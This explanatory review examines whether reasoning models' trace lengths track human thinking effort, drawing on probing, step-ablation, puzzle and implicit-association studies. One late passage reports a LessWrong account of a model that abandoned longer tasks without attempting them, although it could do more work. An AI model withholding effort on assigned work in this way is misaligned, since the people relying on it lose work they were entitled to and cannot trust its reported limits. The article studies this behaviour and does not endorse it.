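On the easier set, the probe and the forced answer often matched the final choice from the start of the trace, well before the second model could identify it. On the harder set, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

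One of the easier questions asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% as soon as the prompt ended. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

On a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that would be right in an older version of the language, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 described how the newer version differs, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. If the researchers had stopped the trace at 90% confidence, they would have recorded the answer R1 later rejected.

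Boppana and colleagues summarize the lag with a performativity rate, which compares how fast the probe's accuracy and the second model's accuracy rise along the trace. A rate near zero means that new text adds about as much to one as to the other. They also tested what would happen if R1 and gpt-oss-120b stopped as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and the probe's prediction became the answer. Goodfire reports the savings:

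| Model and questions | Performativity rate | Tokens saved by stopping | Accuracy, as a share of the full trace's |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, easier set | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| R1, harder set | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, easier set | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, harder set | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

(The paper's abstract gives a saving of up to 80% on the easier set, but its detailed results give 68%.)

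The researchers conclude that reasoning on hard questions is genuine. This conclusion fits R1 better than gpt-oss-120b, whose rate on the harder set was still about half its rate on the easier one. A high rate also mostly reflects how much the probe could predict at the start, because every method predicts the final answer well by the end of an easy trace, and a method that starts out much worse has to improve faster.

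How early the answer is settled also depends on the size of the model. On the easier set, the probe's accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may have to work out some answers that the full R1 can recall.

These results suggest that token counts understate the difference between easy and hard questions. R1 had written about 32% of its tokens by the stopping point on the easier set and 67% on the harder one. If its traces on the harder set were three times as long overall, they would be about six times as long up to the stopping point. The harder set would have the longer traces by either measure, so a correlation across very different tasks might barely change. But within a set of easy questions, much of the variation in length could come from text written after the answer was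 settled.

The number of tokens before the settling point might therefore be a better counterpart to reaction time than the full count. It resembles the deep-thinking ratio, but measures late settling along the trace instead of across the layers for one token. Boppana and colleagues didn't compare this count with human reaction times.

### Changing one step at a time

A probe can show when an answer becomes readable, but not which steps the answer depends on. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this dependence by slightly changing the numbers in one step of a trace and measuring how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that between 30% and 60% of the steps in the study had minimal causal effect on the answers to math questions.

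They did this twice for each step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. With the earlier steps intact, the test shows whether the answer needs this step when the rest of the working is available. With the earlier steps corrupted, it shows whether the step can still lead the model to the answer. The score is the average size of the two effects:

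score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.97 in the first test and from 0.40 to 0.10 in the second. The step's score is then (0.01 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.155. Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it moves the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average.

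On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations. When the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps and asked for the answer again, accuracy hardly fell, but it dropped quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps.

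This doesn't show that the model could have done without the deleted steps. It wrote the remaining steps after the deleted ones, and they may contain results that it needed the deleted steps to find. A further experiment deals with this problem. The researchers trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own traces with half the steps removed, then gave it new problems. Its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488 and its accuracy stayed at 88%, so at least some of the steps had been unnecessary. (The paper describes this as a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third.)

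The score may also miss steps that matter later, because it depends on the answer the model gives if it has to stop immediately after the step. Setting up an equation may not change that answer, because the equation hasn't been solved yet, even if all the later work depends on it. This may partly explain why later steps tended to score higher. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

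Repetition can also hide a calculation's effect on the answer. If a trace calculates 17 × 24 = 408 and then gets 408 again by a different route, a researcher can corrupt either calculation without changing the answer, because the other is still there. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the step-by-step reasoning of 16 models. On grade-school math, a deletion changed DeepSeek-V3.2's answer only 3.6% of the time, although writing out steps had raised its accuracy by 55 percentage points. That gain may be too high, because some of the study's scores without steps look like formatting failures. For example, one model scored 3% on a two-option task, where guessing would score 50%. Still, a model can need its working as a whole without needing any particular sentence, so the 30% to 60% of steps with little effect do not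 measure how much computation was wasted.

### Cutting the trace short

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested larger pieces of the trace in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They cut traces from five models, including both gpt-oss models, at every tenth of their length and made the model answer in one token. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond ranged across models from 31% to 42% without any trace and from 49% to 73% with the full trace. It rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace.

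This agrees with Boppana and colleagues' finding that, on the same questions, the answer often isn't available until late in the trace. But it doesn't show that every late token contributed. A trace often states its answer near the end, and if the cut comes after that point, the model may just repeat the stated answer.

The researchers also replaced each trace with other text of the same length. The ranges cover all five models on GPQA-Diamond and a second, broader set of questions:

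| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy compared with no trace |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |
| The model's own trace with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 points |

Extra length alone had almost no effect, and reasoning about the wrong question often hurt performance. Unlike these models, the small maze models that benefited from traces of the wrong maze had been trained on such traces. The content of a trace evidently matters in models that people actually use, even if many of its sentences are individually unnecessary.

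More reasoning also led to some errors. On GPQA-Diamond, models answered between 7% and 11% of questions correctly with no reasoning trace but incorrectly with the full trace.

### Continuing or starting again

A model that has written 4,000 tokens without an answer may have made progress, or it may be no closer than when it started. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested this by comparing the continuation of a trace with a fresh attempt that used the same total number of tokens. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, each attempted 89 competition problems, giving 178 model-problem pairs.

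Bulut cut each trace at a series of points and let the model continue four times from each, with up to 1,024 more reasoning tokens. Continuations from later points may succeed only because the model has had more tokens in total, not because it had a breakthrough. A solution that takes 2,000 tokens, for example, fits within the limit only once the model has already written about 1,000 of them. A continuation from token 1,024 should therefore be compared with a new attempt that gets 2,048 tokens.

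Only one of the 178 combinations met all three conditions: continuing from some point in the trace usually worked, fresh attempts of equal total length did much worse, and a fresh attempt of 4,096 tokens didn't usually work either. Reasoning traces seem to rarely reach a point that makes an otherwise unreachable solution possible, at least in small models.

The earlier tokens were still useful. Bulut examined 13 long traces by Ministral, nine of which allowed an exact comparison. In all nine, continuing the trace succeeded more often than starting again, by a median of 31 percentage points. The selection favors continuing, because Bulut chose traces whose continuations from the last cut succeeded. For 11 of the 13 traces, fresh attempts usually succeeded when given more tokens. Bulut concludes that the earlier text mostly saves tokens that a new attempt would have to generate again.

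Extra tokens helped Ministral much more than Gemma. Among problems that each model couldn't solve almost immediately, the share that Ministral usually solved in fresh attempts rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192. Gemma's share stayed between 10% and 12%. Long traces from the two models could therefore have the same token count even though only Ministral had much to gain from the length.

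### Dots in place of words

In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman used filler tokens to separate the effect of a trace's meaning from the effect of the computation it allows. They trained small transformers to produce strings of dots between a question and its answer. According to Quanta Magazine, the dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.

One of their tasks was to find out whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Filler suits this task because the network can check many combinations in parallel. Even so, the transformers learned to use the dots only when trained on specially designed examples. The models that Ballon and colleagues tested had no such training, which is consistent with their failure to benefit from random tokens.

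A string of dots can thus help a model compute an answer, and some sensible sentences have almost no effect on the result. Experimenters often put a hint about the answer into a question and check whether the trace mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that a hint can change the answer through the trace even when the trace never mentions it. The lack of a mention therefore doesn't show that the trace played no part in producing the answer.

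### Predicting human times without describing the computation

Yueqing Hu asks in the title of a letter to PNAS whether the traces show "cognitive cost or performative scaffolding". In Hu and Wang's summary, the concern is that a trace may help the model produce suitable later tokens without faithfully representing the computation behind them.

De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning traces don't have to be faithful to account for how much effort human thinking takes, because their correlation uses only the length of a trace. Similarly, a laptop's temperature can indicate how hard it is working without showing what the program does. Hu and Wang accept this point in their later study of effort settings, and compare traces to people's spoken accounts of their own thinking, which don't show that thinking directly either.

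Jessica (2026), in *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense for ascribing little thoughts*, describes a broader version of that comparison, which people use to defend applying words such as "reasoning" and "belief" to machines. They argue that it is unfair to demand complete faithfulness from a model's trace if people can't fully report their own reasoning.

The comparison leaves out a difference in how researchers measure people and models. A person who answers in two seconds and then invents a long explanation still has a reaction time of two seconds. For a model, researchers count all the tokens in the trace, including any unnecessary explanation. The reply is therefore a defense of the claim that trace length predicts human times, but it doesn't show that the model needed all that text to reach its answer. The easy questions in the study by Boppana and colleagues show that much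 of the text may have been unnecessary for that.

Hu and Wang argue that their arithmetic results, such as longer traces for sums with a carry, also limit how performative the traces can be. But scaffolding, like a learned habit, can follow the steps of a problem even if it doesn't describe how the network found the answer.

### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, want researchers to stop calling intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" altogether. They accept that these tokens improve performance, but object to treating them as an explanation of how a model reached its answer. They say this interpretation has little evidence behind it and gives people false confidence.

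They say one consequence of this vocabulary is the use of trace length as a measure of difficulty or effort. They note that researchers have celebrated methods that lengthen traces as learning to reason, and methods that shorten them as learning to reason efficiently.

The readable form of a trace is weak evidence that a model reasons like a person. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces. For its sister model, R1, DeepSeek added training and filtering to make the text easier to read, which is part of why R1's traces resemble a person's working.

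The position paper also criticizes DeepSeek's attention to an "aha moment" in one of its traces. A person says "aha" when something has changed in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state, and that its next forward pass differs only in having one more token in its input.

The activations for earlier tokens remain available to later passes, and a probe can detect when the answer they indicate changes, as it did in the Python example. Boppana and colleagues also looked for reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking in R1's traces on the easier questions. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the other 307. Words like "aha" and "wait" therefore carry some information about the model's uncertainty.

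Moments when the text changes course are weak evidence of a change inside the model. According to the paper's abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts, but a rate of 2.0% against 4.5% doesn't support that. They also didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. The text changed course after the prediction did in some data and before it in other data, and the pattern depended on how a change was defined.

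In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares traces to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the choice of words barely matters. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and points to the published reasoning behind a mathematical proof by one of the company's models. But OpenAI published a rewritten summary of that reasoning, which can't settle how the original text was related to the computation. Even if Kambhampati is right, trace length could still be informative about difficulty, since people probably mumble for longer when something is harder to remember.

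### Waste or checking

People often keep working after they have an answer. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill may add it up again to check for mistakes, and the check is useful even though the total usually stays the same. The tokens a model generates after it settles on an answer could also serve as a check.

Suppose a model settles on an answer after 300 tokens and then writes 700 more. Over 100 questions, the extra text corrects four wrong answers, makes one right answer wrong and leaves 95 unchanged. This raises accuracy by three percentage points, even though a researcher would see the extra text make no difference on nearly every question.

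On the easier set, stopping R1 at 95% confidence saved roughly two thirds of the tokens but lost about one in thirty correct answers. Part of that loss may be due to the probe, since its prediction replaced R1's own answer.

Whether the extra tokens are worth generating depends on how heavily the reward penalizes them. If R1's traces averaged 1,000 tokens and its accuracy was 90%, stopping early would cut 677 tokens per question and lower accuracy by about three percentage points. With a penalty for each token, stopping early would increase the reward only if the penalty were above about 0.00004 per token. R1's reward had no such penalty, so any gain in accuracy justified any number of tokens. Goodfire likewise notes that continuing after reaching a confident answer may be rational if only accuracy counts, and adds that "performative" doesn't mean deceptive.

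Later tokens can correct mistakes. Ballon and colleagues gave stronger models the first fifth of a trace from a weaker model that had been heading for a wrong answer on GPQA-Diamond. The stronger models were right 21% to 34% of the time when they had to answer immediately, and 43% to 68% of the time when they could continue reasoning first.

But text that looks like a check doesn't always work as one. Zhao and colleagues changed numbers in the earlier part of a trace and left a later, correct check unchanged. The model sometimes followed the check and recovered the right answer, but at other times it ignored the check and gave a wrong answer based on the changed numbers. They then shifted the network's activations on the ignored checks in a direction associated with steps that had affected other answers. At best, the model then recovered the right answer in about half of these cases. The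 ignored checks had contained the information the model needed, and they added as many tokens to the trace as they would have if the model had used them.

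## Failed and successful attempts at the same problem

A cost correlation compares different problems. It doesn't show whether the longer attempts at any one problem are the ones that succeed. People and models could agree perfectly on which problems take longer and still differ on this. In the following invented example, people and a model each make 100 attempts at each of three problems:

| Problem | Success rate | People who succeed | People who fail | People, average | Model's successes | Model's failures | Model, average |
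|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 22 s | 14 s | 20 s | 180 tokens | 260 tokens | 200 tokens |
| Medium | 50% | 50 s | 30 s | 40 s | 300 tokens | 500 tokens | 400 tokens |
| Hard | 25% | 110 s | 70 s | 80 s | 500 tokens | 900 tokens | 800 tokens |

People's average time and the model's average trace length both double from each problem to the next, so the correlation between them across problems is 1. But on every problem, people who succeed take longer than people who fail, while the model's successful traces are shorter than its failed ones.

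Pooling the three problems would hide the pattern in the human data. People's successes would average 46 seconds and their failures 47, because half of the failures but only a sixth of the successes come from the hard problem, where every attempt takes longer. Researchers therefore need to separate comparisons between different problems (across-item) from comparisons between attempts at the same problem (within-item).

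### Registering difficulty and continuing to work

Wang looked for this kind of difference in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, a June 2026 paper whose revised version makes more cautious claims than the first. Wang distinguishes difficulty registration, or whether behavior is sensitive to how hard a problem is, from deliberation allocation, or how a person or model distributes further work after running into difficulty. Two students might register the same difficulty by slowing down on the same exam questions, but allocate their work differently if one moves on after five minutes and the other keeps writing until the bell.

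The data cover the ARC puzzles, the short stories used to test intuitive reasoning, and the relational problems, with answers from people and six reasoning models. Wang's analysis gives each problem its own baseline, so the results reflect differences between attempts at the same problem. These are the lengths of successful attempts relative to failed ones, when Wang analyzes people and models separately:

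| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

People's ARC results show the same reversal as the invented example. Puzzles that more people solve take less time, but successful attempts at any one puzzle take longer than failed ones. Models' traces are shorter both on puzzles they solve more often and on successful attempts at the same puzzle.

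Successful human attempts on ARC may take longer partly because of the time needed to enter the answer in the grid. Someone who gives up can submit a nearly blank grid, while a correct answer takes all the edits the puzzle requires. Wang found more edits in longer attempts and reads this as continued engagement, but the same pattern would appear if people needed the extra time to fill in a complete answer. Relational problems require only a choice between two responses, and successful attempts on them were still 52% longer than failed ones. Many of the quick failures on that task were probably guesses.

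The data also don't identify participants, so Wang can't compare one person's long and short attempts. Careful people may be both slower and more accurate, which would produce the human pattern without anyone giving up. Each model attempted each problem only once, so Wang compares different models on the same problem and can't show that R1's own failures on a puzzle are longer than its successes. People and models still differed on ARC when Wang allowed for each model's typical length.

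Relational reasoning is the least certain case. When Wang analyzed people and models together, the result for models reversed, with successful traces about 39% shorter than failed ones. The joint analysis uses the same baseline for people and models on each problem, and nearly all the data behind that baseline are human. A problem that takes people a long time but produces short traces can therefore distort the estimate for models. Such mismatches are probably common, because R1's trace lengths matched human times poorly on this task. The separate analysis seems more reliable, although each model made only five to eight errors. It gives little reason to think that the difference between successful and failed attempts runs in opposite directions for people and models.

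The contrast in the paper's title therefore fits ARC best. Even there, the models failed about 85% of the attempts that Wang could score, so the result mostly describes models working beyond their ability.

A model may produce a long failed trace because it did useful work but made a mistake, or because it was stuck. Wang looked for signs of either by comparing the wording of successful and failed traces of similar length. Failed ARC traces contained more hedging, and failed relational traces repeated more of their earlier wording. Repetition suggests that the model had stopped making progress. Hedging is more ambiguous, since a model could also express doubt just before it finds a mistake.

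### When another step is worthwhile

Wang explains the difference between people and models with a standard idea from the theory of rational decisions, the value of computation:

value of another step = expected improvement in the outcome − cost of the step

It makes sense to keep working on a problem as long as the expected gain is worth more than the time it takes. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 cents to a participant, and another minute of work would raise the chance of finding it by 5 percentage points, so that the minute of work is worth half a cent. A participant who would rather have the minute than half a cent should stop, even if the puzzle is still solvable. A model whose training did not penalize token use has no such reason to stop.

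On this account, a person and a model could have the same estimates of a puzzle's difficulty and the chance of progress, but still stop at different points because the burden of continuing differs. Human failures would then tend to be shorter than model failures. The account is plausible, but the data include no measure of the expected improvement or the burden. A training bias toward long outputs could also produce long failures without any such calculation.

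People don't always do better when they take longer, either. In *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving is moderated by task difficulty and skill*, Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) studied adults in Germany who took a computer-based skills assessment. Longer times were associated with more correct answers in problem solving but fewer in reading. The researchers' explanation is that skilled reading is largely automatic, so a slow answer suggests difficulty, while problem solving requires deliberate steps that take time. The relation also varied with task difficulty and the person's skill.

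A study that compared reasoning models with people on reading tasks might find that failed attempts were longer for both, which would mean that longer failures are not unique to models.

### Twenty attempts by the same model

A cleaner within-item test has one model attempt the same question many times. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, collected 20 responses per question from four open reasoning models. They then compared the accuracy of the shortest trace for each question, the longest and one picked at random. These are the averages over three math competitions:

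| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| 32B student of R1 | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1 (updated version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The longest traces were correct much less often for every model. The comparison leaves out attempts that reached the token limit before the reasoning ended. Most of those would probably have counted as long failures, so including them would have widened the gap.

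Harder questions still took more tokens. Hassid and colleagues sorted the math questions into thirds by each model's success rate. R1's traces averaged 13,000 tokens on the easiest third, 15,500 on the middle third and 28,400 on the hardest. Within the hardest third, however, its correct traces were shorter than its incorrect ones, averaging 23,000 tokens compared with 31,700.

The greater length of failed attempts doesn't show that the extra tokens cause the errors. People stop looking for lost keys once they find them, so successful searches are shorter on average than failed ones, even though every extra minute of looking raises the chance of success. Similarly, a model that finds a good approach early will finish early. Making it stop sooner on its other attempts wouldn't help it find a good approach.

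Hassid and colleagues propose a method that starts several attempts at once, stops the rest when the first one or three finish, and takes the answer from the finished ones, so it doesn't shorten any of the traces it uses. Voting among the first three to finish generally beat voting among all the attempts and used fewer tokens.

Failed traces also changed direction more often. The researchers counted words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", and found an average of 95 in the R1 student's correct math traces and 352 in its incorrect ones. Longer traces have room for more such words, but correct traces usually had fewer even at similar lengths, except for R1 on math. The pattern fits the hedging Wang found in failed ARC traces. Many long failures seem to come from trying one approach after another, which takes a lot of processing but isn't steady progress on a hard problem.

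Shorter traces aren't always more accurate. On GPQA-Diamond, R1's shortest traces were no more accurate than randomly chosen ones (75.8% against 76.2%). On the hardest third of those questions, R1's correct and incorrect traces were equally long on average, and the other three models' correct traces were slightly longer than their incorrect ones. Each question has four answer options, so some correct answers to the hardest questions will be lucky guesses, which would obscure any difference in length.

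Trace length doesn't always rise with difficulty across problems, either. In an example from The Decoder, R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and square the result, although it was less accurate on the two-step task.

### Counting searches instead of tokens

The link between length and failure is weaker among AI agents that look things up. Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (*How AI agents search*, 2026) recorded about a million runs in which agents answered questions by searching a collection of documents, and measured each run's length by its number of searches. On 7,405 questions with known answers, agents in most setups searched less when they answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly, but the differences were generally small.

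Each agent answered each question only once per setup, so its failed and successful attempts were at different questions. Questions that require more searches are probably also harder to get right, which could explain the whole difference even if extra searches always helped.

A short run also reveals little on its own. The smallest agent's runs were short because it hardly searched, averaging about one search per twenty questions, and it got only 20% of the questions right. An agent built on gpt-oss-20b searched much more than one built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but their accuracy with the same search system was nearly the same (45.4% and 44.7%). Some of the longer runs included repeated searches. If the search system hasn't changed, a repeated query should return the same documents, so it lengthens the run without adding information.

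### Apple's puzzles

These comparisons all used problems of moderate difficulty, and failed attempts were longer in some and shorter in others. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles that they could make steadily harder by increasing their size.

The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, and the solver has to move it to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

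As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer traces, but the traces started getting shorter near the size at which accuracy fell to almost zero, even though most were well below the 64,000-token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Ranking the puzzles by trace length could therefore make one that a model always failed seem easier than one it usually solved.

Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a fundamental limit on how reasoning models use computation. Critics replied that the experiment itself had caused many of the failures.

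Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that a full solution for 13 disks, at an estimated ten tokens per move, wouldn't fit within the 64,000-token limit. In a replication that Lawsen cites, a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. But at that rate a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before the limit, and suggests that they misjudged how much room they had.

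The Apple team responded that the models usually made an illegal or wrong move long before they reached the token limit. With eight disks, the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255, which is too early for a token limit to explain.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did this accurately in under 5,000 tokens, whereas a full list of the 32,767 moves would take about 330,000. The models evidently knew the method, even if they couldn't carry out every move in text. The number of tokens a puzzle takes can therefore depend more on the form of the answer than on how hard the puzzle is to solve.

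Small errors also add up. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that a model with a 99.99% chance of getting each move right would complete all 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. The same model would still solve the eight-disk puzzle 97% of the time, so the observed failures require a much higher error rate. An error rate of 1% per move would be enough, since it would reduce the success rate to about 8%. Accumulated errors can explain the collapse in accuracy but not the shorter traces.

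The most serious objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs. The original experiment included such cases and counted the model's answers to them as failures. A short trace on an impossible puzzle might mean that the model had worked out that it had no solution.

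In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main result still held, because most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

### Later tests of the puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable versions of River Crossing, and the model solved some with as many as 100 pairs. The model used the most tokens on four or five pairs with a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, though that version takes about 200 moves. Token counts here tracked how hard it was to find a solution rather than the size of the puzzle.

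The model still failed consistently on the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks up, even when the researchers kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also suggests that output limits are not the main cause of failure, since none of the outputs in its Tower of Hanoi tests reached the 30,000-token limit.

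These results date from 2025, and the puzzle size at which a model fails is a poor guide to how newer models will do. The fall in token use is of more lasting interest. It also appeared in the Gemini experiment, both in the total and in the average per request. The total falls automatically when a run ends at an early mistake. The average per request is a better measure, but it still isn't a fully fair comparison, because runs that end early include only the opening stages of the puzzle.

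Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the model implicitly recognizes a puzzle as beyond it. When they had two copies of the model take turns, the pairs kept using many tokens on puzzles they couldn't solve. The researchers suggest that high token use reflects a belief that a solution is within reach. But they report that the pairs mostly made legal moves back and forth without making progress. A system that can't detect a loop would use just as many tokens, whatever it believed about the puzzle, if anything.

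A model can also write a long trace and then give up. When Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini River Crossing puzzles without letting it run code, it wrote long, flawed traces and then sometimes declared solvable puzzles logically impossible. When it could run code, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a four-person boat.

### Giving up and being able to continue

A short failed attempt might mean that the model had nothing useful left to try, or that it stopped when it could have continued. Changing the incentive while keeping the task the same can help show which. *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that abandoned tasks earlier as they became longer and harder, often without attempting them. When the prompt mentioned that partial progress could earn credit, a large share of the abandoned runs became real attempts, though none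 finished the task.

The model was evidently able to do more work than it did. Because the amount of work changed while the task stayed the same, this is better evidence of what psychologists mean by effort, which a person can withhold, than the length of a single trace. It isn't clear that the promise of credit worked as an incentive. The model may have treated it as an instruction to keep going, more like an effort setting. Testing a plain request to keep going, with no mention of credit, would help separate these explanations.

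## An implicit association test scored in tokens

Psychologists also use reaction times to study attitudes. If people sort words more slowly when flowers share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, psychologists infer that they associate flowers with pleasant things. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) draws a similar inference about reasoning models from token counts. Most of the models tested wrote more when a task went against a common association, including stereotypes about race and gender. Extra tokens are weaker evidence of bias than of difficulty, partly because psychologists disagree about what the human test measures.

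### Slow sorting in people

In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), introduced in 1998, a person sorts words or faces from four categories using two keys. In one part of the race test, White faces and pleasant words share one key, and Black faces and unpleasant words share the other. Another part switches the pairings. Most people sort faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words. Researchers call pairings that match a common association "compatible" and the switched pairings "incompatible".

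As *Should We Stop Looking for a Better Scoring Algorithm* explains, the standard score is

D = (average time for incompatible pairings − average time for compatible pairings) / standard deviation of all the times

Someone who averages 850 milliseconds on incompatible pairings and 700 on compatible ones, with a standard deviation of 300, has a D-score of 0.5. Researchers usually assume that two categories are easier to assign to one key if they are associated in memory, so they take a high score to indicate a strong association.

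*Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test* disputes this, based on data from 115,601 people on 39 topics. It uses a racing diffusion model, in which evidence builds up for each answer and the first answer to reach a threshold is chosen. If the threshold is 60 units and evidence builds up at 100 units per second, the decision takes 0.6 seconds. A harder decision might lower the rate to 75, or a more careful person might raise the threshold to 80. Either change makes the decision take 0.8 seconds. Error rates help distinguish the two, since careful people are slower but more accurate.

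Caution explained a significant share of the variation in D-scores that the ease of the decision did not explain. People tend to be more cautious on the incompatible pairings, which makes them appear more biased than they are, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?* Two of the researchers, LaFollette and Rubez, had earlier found that caution distorts scores more when the topic is socially sensitive (*Dissociating Effects of Automatic from Controlled Processing*, 2023).

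The researchers don't think this invalidates the test. Caution and association may not be fully separate, because a person who slows down only on certain pairings must have noticed something awkward about them. But two people can have the same D-score for different reasons, and a score can predict behavior poorly. Dolan (2026), in *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior*, reports that asking people directly predicted their behavior better than the tests did.

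### The version for reasoning models

Lee and Lai gave models ten tests based on earlier psychological research. Each prompt listed the words for two groups and two attributes, then stated a rule. In the compatible condition of one gender test, the rule was to "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family". The incompatible condition reversed the pairings. The prompt then gave one word from the lists, such as "Steve", and asked the model to choose between "career" and "family". They used every group word with 20 versions of the question, which came to 12,920 requests per model.

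They began with OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later added gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. These are the average token counts for six of the ten tests, with the compatible condition before the arrow and the incompatible condition after it:

| Test | o3-mini | R1 | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 64 → 126 | 196 → 259 | 106 → 194 | 238 → 441 | 232 → 253 |
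| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 59 → 143 | 190 → 244 | 88 → 181 | 243 → 401 | 219 → 249 |
| White and Black names, pleasant and unpleasant | 330 → 522 | 222 → 230 | 140 → 149 | 295 → 317 | 386 → 339 |
| Men and women, career and family | 70 → 99 | 177 → 209 | 94 → 108 | 175 → 181 | 280 → 213 |
| Young and old people, pleasant and unpleasant | 88 → 131 | 213 → 238 | 113 → 121 | 246 → 270 | 207 → 219 |
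| Mental and physical illness, temporary and permanent | 94 → 94 | 216 → 209 | 124 → 128 | 305 → 352 | 194 → 185 |

On average, o3-mini used 53% more tokens in the incompatible condition. The effect was significant in nine tests for o3-mini and eight for R1. OpenAI reported o3-mini's tokens only in blocks of 64, so the sizes of its smaller differences are uncertain.

Lee and Lai also report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the token counts. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. On flowers and weapons, every model except Claude had a d between 0.68 and 1.84. On the three race tests, d was 0.64 to 0.72 for o3-mini but 0.06 to 0.43 for R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen. On the race test in the table, R1 averaged about nine extra tokens, roughly the length of a short clause.

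Only the flower and weapon tests clearly produced the effect in all five models. The paper also counts the age test, but Qwen's difference there was 23 tokens with a standard error of 27, which could easily be chance. The score is highest for flowers and weapons, which is a problem of discriminant validity if it is supposed to measure social bias specifically. It fits better as a measure of associations in general, since people also have strong associations with flowers and insects.

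Claude had the opposite pattern on all six tests of race and gender, writing more in the compatible condition, with d between −0.32 and −0.74. On the tests of flowers, weapons and age, it wrote slightly more in the incompatible condition, as the other models usually did.

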